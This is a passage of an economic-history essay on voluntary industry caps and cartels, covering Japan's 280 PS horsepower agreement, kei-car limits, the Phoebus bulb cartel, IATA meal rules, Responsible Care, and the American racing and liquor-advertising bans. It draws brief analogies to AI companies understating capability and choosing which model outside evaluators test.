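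Mitsubishi's GTO is a better comparison because the maker supplied both figures. Car Throttle reports that Mitsubishi declared 276 hp in Japan and 320 hp for the American version, the 3000GT VR-4, without any mechanical changes. It treats the identical torque figure of 308 lb ft as a sign that the Japanese power figure was too low, but this is weak evidence. Torque is an engine's turning force, and power is torque multiplied by engine speed. At 6,000 revolutions a minute, an engine needs 242 lb ft to make 276 hp and 280 lb ft to make 320 hp, so either engine could reach a peak of 308 lb ft at lower revs. The comparison shows that the Japanese figure was too low only if the two engines were identical, including their electronic settings, and makers often tune the same engine differently for different countries.

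Still, the estimates are all above the stated figure, and enthusiasts commonly knew that makers understated power well before 2004. Several makers very likely sold cars with more than 280 PS, and the strongest models exceeded it by perhaps 10 to 25 per cent.

Rivals could have discovered this by buying a car and testing it, and no doubt they did, but they seem to have tolerated it. Defection would have meant printing a higher number, which anyone could have seen in a brochure. The printed figure therefore held for 15 years while real engine power rose above it. Nothing suggests that JAMA tested engines, as the US Coast Guard had tested a jet ski. An AI company could similarly comply with a cap on reported test scores while building a model that exceeds it.

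The cap still had some effect on real power, however. If the higher estimates are right, the GT-R gained some 50 hp in the ten years from the R32 to the R34. Its successor, which Nissan launched in 2007 after the cap had gone, had 473 hp. Engines improved in the meantime, but a jump of that size suggests that the cap had limited real power, since a maker could sell a 330 hp car as 276 hp but could hardly have done the same with a 470 hp car.

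### Torque, four-wheel drive and special editions

The agreement limited peak power, which an engine produces at only one engine speed, usually a high one. Drivers spend most of their time well below that speed, so engineers could make a car feel much faster by raising mid-range torque without raising peak power.

Published figures for the GT-R show this. Engineering Community gives 353 newton metres of torque for the R32 and 392 for the R34, an increase of 11 per cent at the same declared power. At 4,400 revolutions a minute, those figures equal 221 PS and 246 PS, so a driver accelerating through the middle of the range would have had about 25 PS more, while Nissan still declared 280. The newsletter also describes a 1999 interview in which a Nissan engineer admitted doing this to honour the agreement, although it learned of the interview from a reader. Not every maker or model followed.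 Nissan's *Fairlady Z 300ZX* entry for the 1998 model lists the same power and torque as in 1989.

Whether the cap pushed makers towards four-wheel drive and better handling is less certain. Enthusiasts often credit it with both, and the theory of semicollusion would predict such a shift. But the R32 already had four-wheel drive when it went on sale in 1989, so Nissan must have developed the system before the agreement could have had any effect. Motor racing is another explanation, because the rules of the time required makers to base their racing and rally cars on models they sold to the public. This gave them a reason to put strong engines and four-wheel drive into road cars, whatever power they advertised.

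*JDM 280horsepower gentlemans agreement came to the end* (go go go, 2004), a forum post summarising a report from the Japanese newspaper Sankei, says that some people in the industry instead blamed the limit for holding back chassis, brakes and suspension, because engineers designed the whole car around 280 PS. Both views could be right, since a car can handle very well with 280 PS and still need better brakes before it can safely use 400 PS.

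Makers could also sell more power openly because, according to Car Throttle, the agreement exempted cars from their in-house tuning divisions. Nissan's division produced the 400R, a reworked Skyline GT-R with 400 PS, and Subaru's sold an Impreza, the S201, with 300 PS. The forum post lists two more Subarus above the limit, at 293 and 320 PS. These cars were too rare to start a horsepower race, and they gave the keenest customers an alternative to foreign brands. BMW made a similar exception for its M division.

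### Why the limit ended in 2004

The agreement had already ended when Honda presented its new Legend, a large saloon with 300 PS, in October 2004, although Honda usually gets the blame or credit for breaking it. The Autopian's *Electric Family Cars Are Becoming Too Powerful* quotes a 2004 Car and Driver report saying that Honda "officially broke the agreement" with that car. The forum summary of the Sankei report, which appeared in June, says that JAMA had decided to terminate the limit. By early August, GlobeCLK was naming the Legend as the first car that would exceed it. Honda then advertised the 300 PS engine in its press material.

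The members therefore seem to have ended the cap together. A trade association can release all its members at once, so none has to take the criticism for going first. Lexus hoped Audi would go first and take that criticism in the case of the German speed limiter.

JAMA's public reason for ending the limit was that there was no safety case for keeping it. The News Wheel reports that Itaru Koeda told the press in July 2004 that JAMA had found no relationship between speed and road deaths. The word "speed" is probably wrong, since the agreement concerned power and it would have been extraordinary to deny that speed matters. The article also calls Koeda a former chairman, but Koeda (2005) was still writing as chairman in *New Year's Message* the following January.

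Even if Koeda said power, there is some reason to doubt the finding. JAMA's members wanted the limit gone. For 15 years they had also declared nearly the same power for all their strongest cars, which would make it hard to compare crash rates at 280 and 400 PS using official figures. Few cars on Japanese roads were close to the limit, so an effect among fast cars might not show up in the national total. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body quoted by The Autopian, has found that more powerful vehicles are more likely to exceed the speed limit. The Cabinet Office listed lower speeds before impact among the reasons for the fall in Japanese road deaths, along with greater use of seat belts and tougher penalties for drink-driving.

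The timing also doesn't fit a simple story in which the cap ended because the danger had passed. Deaths kept rising after the makers adopted the cap and peaked at about 11,450 in 1992. They then fell, and JAMA counted 8,326 in 2002. If falling deaths had been enough to end the cap, it could have ended in the late 1990s. Accidents of all kinds, meanwhile, reached a record in 2004, the year the cap ended. Deaths kept falling afterwards, to 4,914 in 2009, according to the Cabinet Office's *第４回 最高速度違反による交通事故対策検討会 議事録* (2010). This shows that lifting the cap caused no disaster, but not that power was harmless, because many other things were making roads safer. The safety argument had become weak enough for JAMA to drop it in public, but something else must have made JAMA want to drop it.

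Foreign competition is the better explanation. *（社）日本自動車工業会におけるＶＯＣ排出抑制の実態と要望* (2004), a JAMA presentation on paint fumes, lists 14 member companies and claims to cover the whole industry, so importers were the only important outsiders. They had exceeded the limit from the start. BMW's 12-cylinder saloon of 1987 had 300 PS, only slightly more than the Japanese maximum. By 2004, according to the Sankei summary, 400 hp was no longer a surprise in a Porsche or an AMG Mercedes. The gap between the Japanese limit and these imported cars had grown from about 20 PS to more than 100.

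The same summary mentions the cost of working to two standards. Japanese makers already sold cars with more than 280 PS abroad, including large Lexus and Infiniti saloons, and had to prepare weaker versions, or at least different power figures, for Japan. Toyota was also about to launch Lexus in Japan, in 2005, to compete with German makers whose cars had no such limit. GlobeCLK adds that the transport ministry had come to think that lifting the limit would help the economy and the companies' image. If so, the threat of a law had largely disappeared too, though a forum post is weak evidence of the ministry's views. The same post says the makers were also working to lift a 100 PS limit on motorcycles.

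The first car to officially exceed the limit was the Honda Legend, as one would expect if foreign rivals were the main pressure on the agreement. Enthusiasts knew that a GT-R had more than 276 hp and bought it on its reputation. Someone choosing between a Honda and a Mercedes saloon was more likely to compare the official figures, and a maker gains little from extra power if its customers believe a brochure that understates it.

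Understating horsepower probably made the cap last longer than an honest limit would have. If makers could give customers extra power without declaring it, the cap restricted them less and they had less reason to end it. But understatement helped only the cars whose buyers knew about the extra power, and makers could not hide enough of it to match a 400 hp import. Many people think instead that the cap ended because nobody was really keeping it. Car Throttle calls it "comical at best" and says its end was inevitable from the first day.

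### The 64 PS limit on kei cars

Kei cars have their own limit, 64 PS, which has lasted more than twice as long. People usually trace it to 1987, when Suzuki launched a 64 PS version of its Alto and the other makers settled on the same figure. As with the Fairlady Z, the power of the strongest car on sale became the ceiling. The limit still appears to be in place in 2026. Honda's electric N-One e:, launched in September 2025, produces exactly 64 PS.

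The power limit is voluntary, but the law defines the kei class. The government created the category in 1949 to encourage people to buy cars and to help the industry grow. Since October 1998, kei cars have been limited to 3.4 metres in length, 1.48 metres in width, 2 metres in height and an engine size of 660 cubic centimetres. In return, the owner of a new private kei car pays an annual tax of 10,800 yen, compared with 25,000 yen for the smallest-engined ordinary cars and 30,500 yen for those between 1 and 1.5 litres.

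A carmaker has little to gain by breaking the 64 PS cap on kei cars. Most people buy a kei car because it is cheap to own and easy to park, and a buyer who badly wants power can choose an ordinary car and pay the higher tax. A 660 cc engine can produce more than 64 PS, but the maker would have to spend money to achieve this. Breaking the 280 PS limit offered more profit because that limit applied to cars that people bought for their power.

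Kei car makers also share a tax advantage that they could lose. The government reduced it in 2015 by raising the annual tax on new kei cars from 7,200 to 10,800 yen. A horsepower race in a class meant for modest cars would give politicians an argument for cutting it further. The carmakers that defended the 280 PS limit had no comparable privilege at stake, and by 2004 they seem to have had little to fear from the government either.

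Kei car makers also face little foreign competition, because a foreign firm would have to design a car to dimensions that hardly any other country uses. The British firm Caterham has sold a tiny two-seater in Japan that qualifies as a kei car and gets at least 80 PS out of a Suzuki engine. This shows that the cap keeps kei cars less powerful than they could be and that an outsider can ignore it, but Caterham sells too few cars to take customers from Suzuki or Honda. Outside the kei class, Porsche and Mercedes could sell the same models in Tokyo as in Stuttgart, and they were after the Japanese makers' most profitable buyers.

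Electric cars may put more strain on the limit. The legal cap on engine size does not apply to a car without an engine, so only the voluntary limit restrains the power of an electric kei car. Competition has already shifted to torque, much as it did with the GT-R. Nissan's electric Sakura has the standard 64 PS but 195 newton metres of torque, nearly twice as much as a typical turbocharged petrol kei car. In October 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD unveiled an electric kei car designed for Japan. BYD is a far larger outsider than Caterham and could add more power at little cost.

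## Monitoring and fines: the light-bulb cartel and later self-regulation

The companies that made most of the world's light bulbs between the wars belonged to a cartel known as Phoebus, after the Geneva company that ran it. From 1925 they limited the life of an ordinary household bulb to 1,000 hours and fined members whose bulbs lasted too long. They also tested each other's products, which Japanese carmakers do not seem to have done with their engines.

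Clear cases of firms agreeing to lower quality are rare. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) explains that markets usually offer both cheap, poor products and expensive, good ones, depending on what people want to buy. If every member of a pact drops the better product, an outsider can sell it.

### Quotas and patents

The European lamp makers first tried a simpler pact, a shared price list, which collapsed in February 1924, about four months before it was due to expire. In *United States v. General Electric Co*, Judge Forman (1949) quoted a letter from that April by J. M. Woodward, who represented General Electric's foreign arm in Europe. Woodward wrote that the head of Germany's Osram was convinced a price list was useless by itself and had persuaded Philips of the Netherlands to divide their profits. Woodward agreed to bring in General Electric's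 affiliates if the new pact lasted at least twelve years, though Philips had wanted three to five. A longer pact gives each member more future profit to lose by cheating.

*Monograph of the electrical industry*, written while the agreement was in force, describes its terms. Each member received a share of world sales based on its turnover in a single year, and kept that share as the market grew. Members exchanged inventions for compensation and could inspect each other's factories. They rejected a joint sales organisation and left prices to national associations.

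The quotas made the limit on bulb life easier to keep, because a firm with a fixed share of sales had much less to gain from winning its rivals' customers with a longer-lasting bulb. All the members benefited from shorter-lived bulbs, because customers had to replace them sooner. A lamp that burns for 10,000 hours needs four bulbs if each lasts 2,500 hours, and ten if each lasts 1,000.

General Electric used patents to enforce quotas in the United States, where Phoebus did not operate. According to Forman's summary of the government's complaint, General Electric's main licensee, Westinghouse, paid a royalty of 1 per cent on sales within its quota and 30 per cent on any excess. Exceeding the quota by 5 per cent counted as a breach of the licence. Smaller licensees had to open their books, warehouses and factories to General Electric's inspectors. A firm that lost its licence could no longer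 legally use the patents, so General Electric could enforce quotas through the courts as well as through its own fines. Phoebus members also relied on each other's inventions, which presumably discouraged them from leaving.

### The laboratory and the fines

In a 2014 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the historian Markus Krajewski described how the Phoebus cartel policed bulb life. According to HughPickens.com's summary, *The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy*, household bulbs had typically lasted 1,500 to 2,500 hours before the cartel. Phoebus required each factory to send samples regularly to a central laboratory in Switzerland, and fined members whose bulbs lasted too long or not long enough. A table from 1929 set the fines in Swiss francs according to the number of excess hours.

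A bulb that burns continuously reaches 1,000 hours in 42 days and 2,500 hours in 104 days, so the laboratory could have detected violations within a few months. However, a factory that chose its own samples could send the laboratory short-lived bulbs and sell longer-lasting ones. Outside evaluators face a similar problem if an AI lab chooses which model they test.

Members could also cheat by selling bulbs designed for a slightly higher voltage than their customers' supply. By a common engineering rule of thumb, running a bulb 5 per cent below its design voltage nearly doubles its life, so a bulb that lasted 1,000 hours in the laboratory could last almost 2,000 in a customer's home. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained to another cartel executive about members who ignored voltages, and warned that the industry must not "sink back into the same mire" of long-lived lamps.

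According to the figures usually quoted from Krajewski's article, average bulb life fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in the financial year 1933–34, so customers needed about 49 per cent more bulbs for the same hours of light. The average bulb still lasted a fifth longer than the limit, so the fines changed what members made but did not bring full compliance.

Fining a cheat costs a cartel less than the permanent race in Friedman's argument. In the earlier starting case, a firm earns 15 per period by cheating, 10 under the cap and 6 in a race, with a discount factor of 0.9. A firm that cheats for two periods gains 5 in each, worth 9.5 when it starts. If the others catch it two periods after it starts, the fine must be 9.5/0.81, or about 11.7, to cancel that gain. The firm should agree to pay, because refusing would start a race that costs it 40. If the other members receive the money,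 the group as a whole loses nothing.

But fines do not allow a cap to survive slower detection. If a firm cheats for five periods before it is caught, the necessary fine is 34.7, which the firm would still pay to avoid losing 40 in a race. After six periods the necessary fine is 44.1, and the firm would rather race. The limit is still five periods, because a firm pays the fine only to avoid a race.

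### Was 1,000 hours a reasonable limit?

Engineers defended the limit because a longer-lasting bulb gives less light for the same electricity. A filament lasts longer if it runs cooler, but a cooler filament turns more of the electricity into heat.

By the same rule of thumb, running a bulb 5 per cent below its design voltage reduces its light by about 16 per cent and its electricity use by about 8 per cent, so a customer who wants the original amount of light needs nearly 10 per cent more electricity. For a 60-watt bulb, that is almost 6 kilowatt-hours more over 1,000 hours, in return for saving about half a bulb. If standard and long-life bulbs cost the same, the long-life bulb is worth buying only when a bulb costs more than about 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The best bulb life therefore depends on local prices, and also on how hard the bulb is to reach. If a cartel also raises the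 price of bulbs, customers have more reason to want long-lasting ones.

Britain's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission rejected the charge that Phoebus had shortened bulb life to sell more bulbs. Its *Report on the supply of electric lamps* (1951) argued that no single life could suit every customer, so any standard had to be a compromise. Manufacturers had told the Commission that 1,000 hours was the best compromise, and nobody had offered evidence to the contrary. According to a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*, makers were already designing ordinary lamps to last at least 1,000 hours on average before Phoebus.

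That last point is not conclusive, because a minimum of 1,000 hours allows a maker to sell a bulb that lasts 2,500, while Phoebus fined members for doing so. If customers had preferred the shorter-lived bulbs, the cartel would hardly have needed the fines. A defender of the cartel could reply that customers notice when a bulb fails but not when it wastes electricity, so competition might push makers to build bulbs that last too long. But makers could have solved that problem by printing the light output on the box.

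Forman accepted that a lamp's life and brightness were inseparable, but found that General Electric had chosen the life of its American lamps mainly for profit. The Spectator's *E Luce Luceillum* (1951) reported that the British makers' association could still veto lamps that lasted longer than a set time. The association, whose members supplied about 60 per cent of Britain's lamps (Hansard, 1951), said its restrictions prevented cut-throat competition and kept employment stable. Neither reason concerns brightness. After a later Commission inquiry, a leading maker added a long-life lamp to its range (Hansard, 1969), so at least one firm thought some customers wanted one. Most likely, 1,000 hours was a reasonable compromise for many customers, and the cartel enforced it to sell more bulbs.

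### How Phoebus ended

Phoebus could fine its members but not outsiders. Around 1930 Sweden's consumer cooperatives opened their own lamp factory, Luma, to sell bulbs below the cartel's prices, and cooperatives in other Nordic countries later joined them. Small Japanese workshops also exported cheap bulbs, although Tokyo Electric, a large Japanese maker, belonged to the cartel. General Electric told the American court that Japan's exporters benefited from a devalued currency and cheap materials and labour. Patents also gave established firms less protection, because General Electric's most important American patents had expired by 1933.

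The members had meant the agreement to last until 1955, but the war made cooperation impossible in 1939. Although outsiders had weakened the cartel by then, its members had not abandoned it. The American judgment against General Electric came in 1949, too late to have ended the agreement.

### How long cartels last

Phoebus lasted longer than most cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared studies of price-fixing and market-sharing cartels and found that average durations ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Some of the samples were:

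| Cartels studied | Number | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| International, 1920–1939 | 71 | 3.7 years (average, excluding those the war interrupted) |
| American export associations, 1918–1965 | 125 | 5.3 years (median) |
| American prosecutions, 1955–1997 | 1,348 | 5.4 years (average) |
| Legal Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | 40 | 10 years (average) |
| International, prosecuted in the 1990s | 42 | About 5 years (average) |

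Many cartels collapse within a year, while between 12 and 37 per cent of those in the samples lasted ten years or more. Only 28 of the cartels from 1920 to 1939 ended for reasons other than the war, and those lasted 3.7 years on average, compared with 8.3 years for all cartels from that period. The lower figure probably understates how long cartels last, because it leaves out those that were still working in 1939.

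Stigler thought secret cheating was the main danger to a cartel. Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating sometimes ends cartels, but that new entrants and disputes over the terms end them more often. Members may need to renegotiate their shares when demand or costs change, and the talks can fail even if everyone has kept to the old terms. Successful cartels rely less on price wars than on monitoring, such as members' regular reports to each other or to a third party. Industries with many small firms can also sustain a cartel, but almost always with a trade association's help.

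A later study, Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, supports the idea that patient firms keep pacts better. It analysed more than 500 cartels that the American government prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, because high rates make future profits worth less today.

Many of the cartels in these samples are there because they were prosecuted, so undetected cartels may have been different. The studies also cover agreements on prices and market shares, not product performance. They still give a reason to doubt that better policing alone will protect a performance cap from competition by firms outside the agreement.

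### Airline sandwiches

Governments can keep out companies that don't join an industry agreement. In the 1950s an airline needed permission from the governments at both ends of a route, and those governments generally approved the fares that airlines agreed on through their trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA). Iceland's Loftleiðir, which stayed outside IATA and sold cheaper transatlantic tickets, was a rare exception.

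Because IATA members charged the same fares, they competed on food. New Statesman (2013) reports that worries about falling profit margins led IATA to regulate meals in the mid-1950s. IATA also regulated seating, since extra legroom gave passengers a better product for the same fare. When its airlines introduced economy class in 1958, they could serve those passengers only coffee, tea, mineral water and simple cold sandwiches, according to View from the Wing's *How Airlines Colluded To Ensure Onboard Food Would Be Awful*.

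The Scandinavian airline SAS served elaborate open sandwiches, and Pan American complained that its European rivals were passing off full meals as sandwiches. Time's *So Much for the Sandwich* (1958) reports that IATA's director general, Sir William Hildred, ruled that a sandwich had to be cold, simple and inexpensive, with a "substantial and visible" chunk of bread. He banned overgenerous helpings and luxuries such as smoked salmon, oysters and caviar. SAS received a $20,000 fine, but most other European airlines escaped punishment, according to Time's *How the Great Sandwich War of 1958 Changed the Way We Eat*.

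Pan American could easily find out what its rivals served, since any passenger could see it. The airlines disagreed about what counted as a sandwich. Even after the ruling, a spokesman for one airline said the company would serve the same food and, if necessary, roll up the ham to show a piece of bread.

The fine may not have hurt SAS much. Reader's Digest's *First in inflight service* describes the publicity as priceless, and also claims that the United States threatened to revoke the airline's licence. Losing access to America would have hurt SAS far more than the $20,000 fine. But the article dates the dispute to 1954, four years before the ruling, so its account of the threat may be unreliable. The restrictions on food lasted until governments deregulated air travel in the 1970s.

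### Responsible Care: a programme without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself with almost no penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged public opinion of the whole industry. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) created Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. Every CMA member had to adopt it.

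King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), explain that the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) could do little to members that ignored it. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes required firms to reduce waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could meet part of the pollution code by using less office paper. Firms assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. The CMA could expel a company but had never done so for breaking the codes.

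Such a programme can appeal most to the firms that perform worst. In an invented example, membership costs 2 and cleaning up a dirty factory costs 10. The programme's reputation is worth 3 to a clean firm and 8 to a dirty one, which has more to fear from lawsuits and protesters. If nobody checks, the clean firm gains 1 by joining and the dirty firm gains 6 without cleaning anything. If the public then notices how dirty the members are, and the reputation becomes worth 2 less to each firm, the clean firm leaves and the dirty one stays. If inspectors expel members that fail to clean up, the dirty firm would have to spend 12 for a benefit worth 8, so it either stays out or finds a cheaper way to improve.

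Economists use "adverse selection" for the tendency of poor performers to join a self-regulation program, and "moral hazard" for the risk that firms make less effort once membership protects them from criticism.

King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. About 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

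Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join the programme, as were large and well-known firms, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join.

They also found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. They allowed for differences in size, visibility and earlier emissions, and in some calculations compared each firm or facility only with itself over time. This does not prove that Responsible Care achieved nothing. Members had to advise their suppliers and customers on environmental practice, and may have pressured non-members to improve. If members and non-members improved together, comparing them would not show the program's effect. Emissions data are also a poor measure of emergency planning, which the codes covered too.

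The programme did help the industry's reputation. King, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), reports evidence that it raised chemical firms' share prices by reducing public concern. Barnett and King found that it also reduced the harm that spread from participants to the rest of the industry. Members could share in these benefits without cutting their own pollution, so they had reason to keep the programme but little reason to obey it.

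The CMA's successor later made the programme stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a vice president said a new management system had replaced the old codes and a compulsory security programme now required third-party verification. King says more recent research points to a positive effect from such changes, with participants more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

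### Promises under a regulator's eye

A regulator can provide the scrutiny that a trade association lacks. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked when facilities that had promised to police themselves improved their compliance with the law.

Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Firms that promise under threat may only want the threat to go away, and lose interest once it has. Alternatively, firms that volunteer without a threat may already have been planning to improve, in which case removing threats would not make reluctant firms more likely to keep their promises.

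Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to follow through. Together with the finding that dirtier firms were keener to join Responsible Care, this suggests that the firms a voluntary programme most needs to change may be willing to join but unlikely to keep their promises unless someone checks.

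## How one firm's exit ends a pact: the racing ban and the liquor advertising ban

In June 1957, American carmakers agreed through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, to stop supporting motor racing and to stop advertising speed and horsepower. Nobody checked whether they complied. Within a few years the biggest of them were racing in secret, and in 1962 Ford openly withdrew. American distillers kept a similar agreement for much longer. They kept spirits advertising off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, until one of them, Seagram, began showing commercials on small stations in 1996.

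Both pacts limited how firms could promote their products, not the products themselves. But firms had much the same temptation to cheat as they would under a performance cap.

### The racing resolution

The average American car of 1956 had more than 140 horsepower, twice as much as in 1930, and average top speed had risen from 66 to 97 mph, according to Time's *The Horsepower Race*. Carmakers advertised this power and demonstrated it in stock-car races, which used modified versions of ordinary sedans.

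Rotella, in *GM's Infamous Racing Ban of 1963*, traces the idea for the pact to February 1957, when General Motors' president, Harlow Curtice, proposed it to the association. Popular histories often blame the pact on a crash. Jalopnik's *How The 1957 Racing Ban Killed American Factory Race Teams Overnight* names the Mille Miglia, an Italian road race where a Ferrari crashed that May, killing both men in it and nine spectators. The carmakers had kept racing after a far worse crash at Le Mans in 1955, which killed about 80 people.

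Sports Illustrated's *Still Burning Up the Sand* (1958) gave a political motive, the makers' fear that Congress, which kept questioning them about horsepower, would set a legal limit. Time reported that the makers were also tired of the expense. Pontiac, a division of General Motors (GM), won its first race in NASCAR, the main stock-car series, in the same month as Curtice's proposal, so GM was not trying to escape a contest it was losing.

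The directors voted unanimously for the resolution and stopped lending a pace car to the Indianapolis 500. An executive told Sports Illustrated's *Events & Discoveries* (1957) that they had repeatedly reworded the text to avoid accusations of collusion. According to Rotella, each company independently undertook to play down performance. No account mentions an inspector or a penalty, either of which would have made the resolution look more like a cartel.

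At first the manufacturers complied. At the Daytona Beach speed trials in February 1958, Sports Illustrated's reporter found only three men from the big manufacturers, two on holiday and one watching the safe-driving tests. A year earlier the manufacturers had sent many engineers and publicists. But dealers and enthusiasts still raced the new models, and three of them broke the previous year's records. A private owner's win could still sell cars, so the manufacturers had a reason to help the best drivers.

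### Secret racing and Ford's exit

By 1962 each of the big three manufacturers had an arrangement with private teams. Sports Illustrated's *Scorecard* (1962) named John Holman and Ralph Moody for Ford, Ray Nichels for Pontiac, Jim Rathmann for Chevrolet, and the drivers Lee and Richard Petty for Plymouth, a Chrysler brand. Sports Illustrated's *The cars with the secret ingredients* (1962) described how Holman and Moody built their $7,000 racers from a high-performance Ford, using heavy-duty parts from Ford's catalogue. A trade reporter quoted in SPEED SPORT's *NASCAR In 1962* (2023) pointed out that manufacturers openly listed such parts as "optional equipment" in specifications they filed with the association itself.

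Rivals therefore easily detected the cheating, but a company could always say that a private customer had bought the parts and won the race.

Ford executives later told their side in Sports Illustrated's *Someone Up There Said 'Let's Race,' and Lo Ford Came Flying* (1967). In 1960 a product planner came back from Daytona complaining that 75,000 people had been looking at Pontiacs. He and Donald Frey, a young engineer, sent a memo to Ford's president, Robert McNamara, asking whether he was interested in racing, and McNamara said he was. They put a larger engine into a Ford, rented the Daytona track when nobody was around, and reached 145 mph. The executives told these stories after years of winning and probably embellished them. But if they remembered McNamara's answer correctly, Ford's president approved the breach.

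In April 1961 Ford bought Autolite, a spark plug maker with a $2 million racing programme. Henry Ford II, Ford's chairman, argued that the pact did not cover a parts supplier whose racing contracts predated the purchase. Two months later he became president of the association.

GM, which had proposed the pact, benefited most from it while the companies raced in secret. According to Bleacher Report, GM's cars won 41 NASCAR races in 1961 and Ford's won seven. GM then won 18 of the first 20 races of 1962, while Ford won none.

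Henry Ford II withdrew his company in June 1962, while he was still president of the association. He said that members had kept to the resolution for a while, but that some car divisions, "including our own", had interpreted it more and more freely. Sports Illustrated later described Ford as tired of losing to rivals that, like Ford, were officially not racing.

Unlike secret racing, open racing gave Ford results it could advertise. After Fords took the first five places in the Daytona 500 in February 1963, the company launched an advertising campaign around the win, as SPEED SPORT's *NASCAR In 1963* (2023) describes.

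Chrysler followed at once, saying Ford's exit had cancelled the agreement. In April of that year, a congressman had warned that the carmakers were breaking their promise. Congress now talked of an investigation, but it never limited horsepower.

### Why General Motors held back

In January 1963 GM's top executives ordered the divisions to end their racing programmes and stop selling their racing engines. This was the opposite of the response in Friedman's argument, where the other firms punish a defector by racing too. A former Pontiac engineer told Rotella that anyone caught disobeying would lose their job. Several leading Pontiac drivers moved to Ford, whose cars won 18 of 26 races between May and September.

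GM sold more cars than all other American makers combined, and the Justice Department was investigating it under competition law. It had less use for extra sales than Ford did, and more to fear from Washington. Rotella points out that the government never filed the threatened suit, though many accounts treat the investigation as the whole explanation. He emphasizes a speech on 18 January by Roy Abernethy, head of the smaller rival American Motors, who warned that advertising speed would attract the government's attention. GM's executives met within hours. The timing suggests that the speech influenced them, but no record of their reasons has come to light. Either way, an open race seems to have looked riskier to GM than to its smaller rivals.

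GM also gave up less than it appeared to. Chevrolet had built five lightweight Corvettes for racing and quickly passed two to private teams. According to Revs Institute's *1963 Chevrolet Corvette Grand Sport*, it later took them back and improved them, and they raced in the Bahamas that December. Pontiac used what it had learned from racing to build the GTO, a fast road car. By 1967 Sports Illustrated was naming the GTO and two Chevrolets as the cars to beat in illegal races on Detroit's streets. GM had left the track, where speed endangered mainly drivers and spectators, but its cars were competing on the public roads that had worried Congress.

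American Motors instead advertised its restraint. In 1964 it bought newspaper ads condemning the "glamorizing of excessive horsepower", according to the Povich Center's *Povich vs. Auto Racing*. Like Volvo with its 180 km/h limit, it could present restraint as a reason to buy its cars.

Ford and Chrysler, meanwhile, were soon spending heavily to compete in racing. Around September 1962, about three months after leaving the pact, Chrysler began redesigning an engine it had abandoned in the 1950s. Sports Illustrated's *Swoop of a Secret Weapon* (1964) reported that Chrysler kept the engine so secret that its publicity men learned of it three days before the cars were delivered to Daytona, where Plymouths took the first three places in 1964. Ford planned to spend nearly $14 million on racing in 1968, but a strike forced it to cut the budget.

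### Seagram tests the liquor ban

The distillers adopted their advertising ban in the years after Prohibition, when they had only just got their licences back and were politically weak. A spokeswoman for their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), told The Christian Science Monitor that they had offered to stay off the radio as a peace gesture (*Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, 1996). They later treated television as "radio with pictures". Congress gave them a reason to continue by holding six sets of hearings on alcohol advertising between 1948 and 1954, according to the Congressional Research Service (1985). Brewers and winemakers never joined the ban.

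*Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (Regulation, 1998) reports that between 1970 and 1995 the share of spirits in the American alcohol market fell from 44 to 29 per cent, while beer's rose from 45 to 59 per cent. It also reports that annual sales of spirits fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996.

The advertising ban may not have caused much of this decline. Industry analysts also blamed healthier habits and greater awareness of drink-driving laws. Most of the loss was in whisky, while vodka, rum and tequila were growing under the same ban. The Federal Trade Commission had found no reliable evidence that advertising makes people drink significantly more. Advertising might still persuade a whisky drinker to switch to beer, and the distillers evidently believed that it did.

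In late 1995 Seagram's executives set out their plan in a 27-page memo. They considered announcing that they would stop observing the ban and immediately running a prominent vodka commercial, but decided to start quietly on cable or local stations. The first commercial, for Crown Royal whisky, ran in March 1996 during a little-watched equestrian event on cable. In June it appeared on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas.

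President Clinton criticised Seagram, and a congressman introduced a bill to turn the ban into law, but it made no progress. Two members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, expressed concern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV Regulators Are Focusing on Liquor Ads by Seagram*. Viewers hardly reacted, and Seagram received about 100 calls with mixed opinions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. The commercials stopped after a month, but Seagram restarted them in more cities in the autumn.

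Seagram's rivals let it take the criticism. United Distillers said it supported Seagram's right to advertise but had no plans to do so itself. Yet its own planned whisky campaign had already ended a similar ban in Britain, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Other distillers then began approaching stations. On 7 November 1996 the policy board of DISCUS, whose members sold about 90 per cent of the country's spirits, voted unanimously to end the ban, releasing all members at once, as the Japanese trade association did when it ended the horsepower limit.

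The threat of a law had also weakened. In May 1996 the Supreme Court had struck down a Rhode Island ban on advertising liquor prices. The Congressional Research Service's *Prohibiting Television Advertising of Alcoholic Beverages* (2002) concluded that courts would probably uphold a ban on liquor commercials during the day and evening, but might strike down a 24-hour ban.

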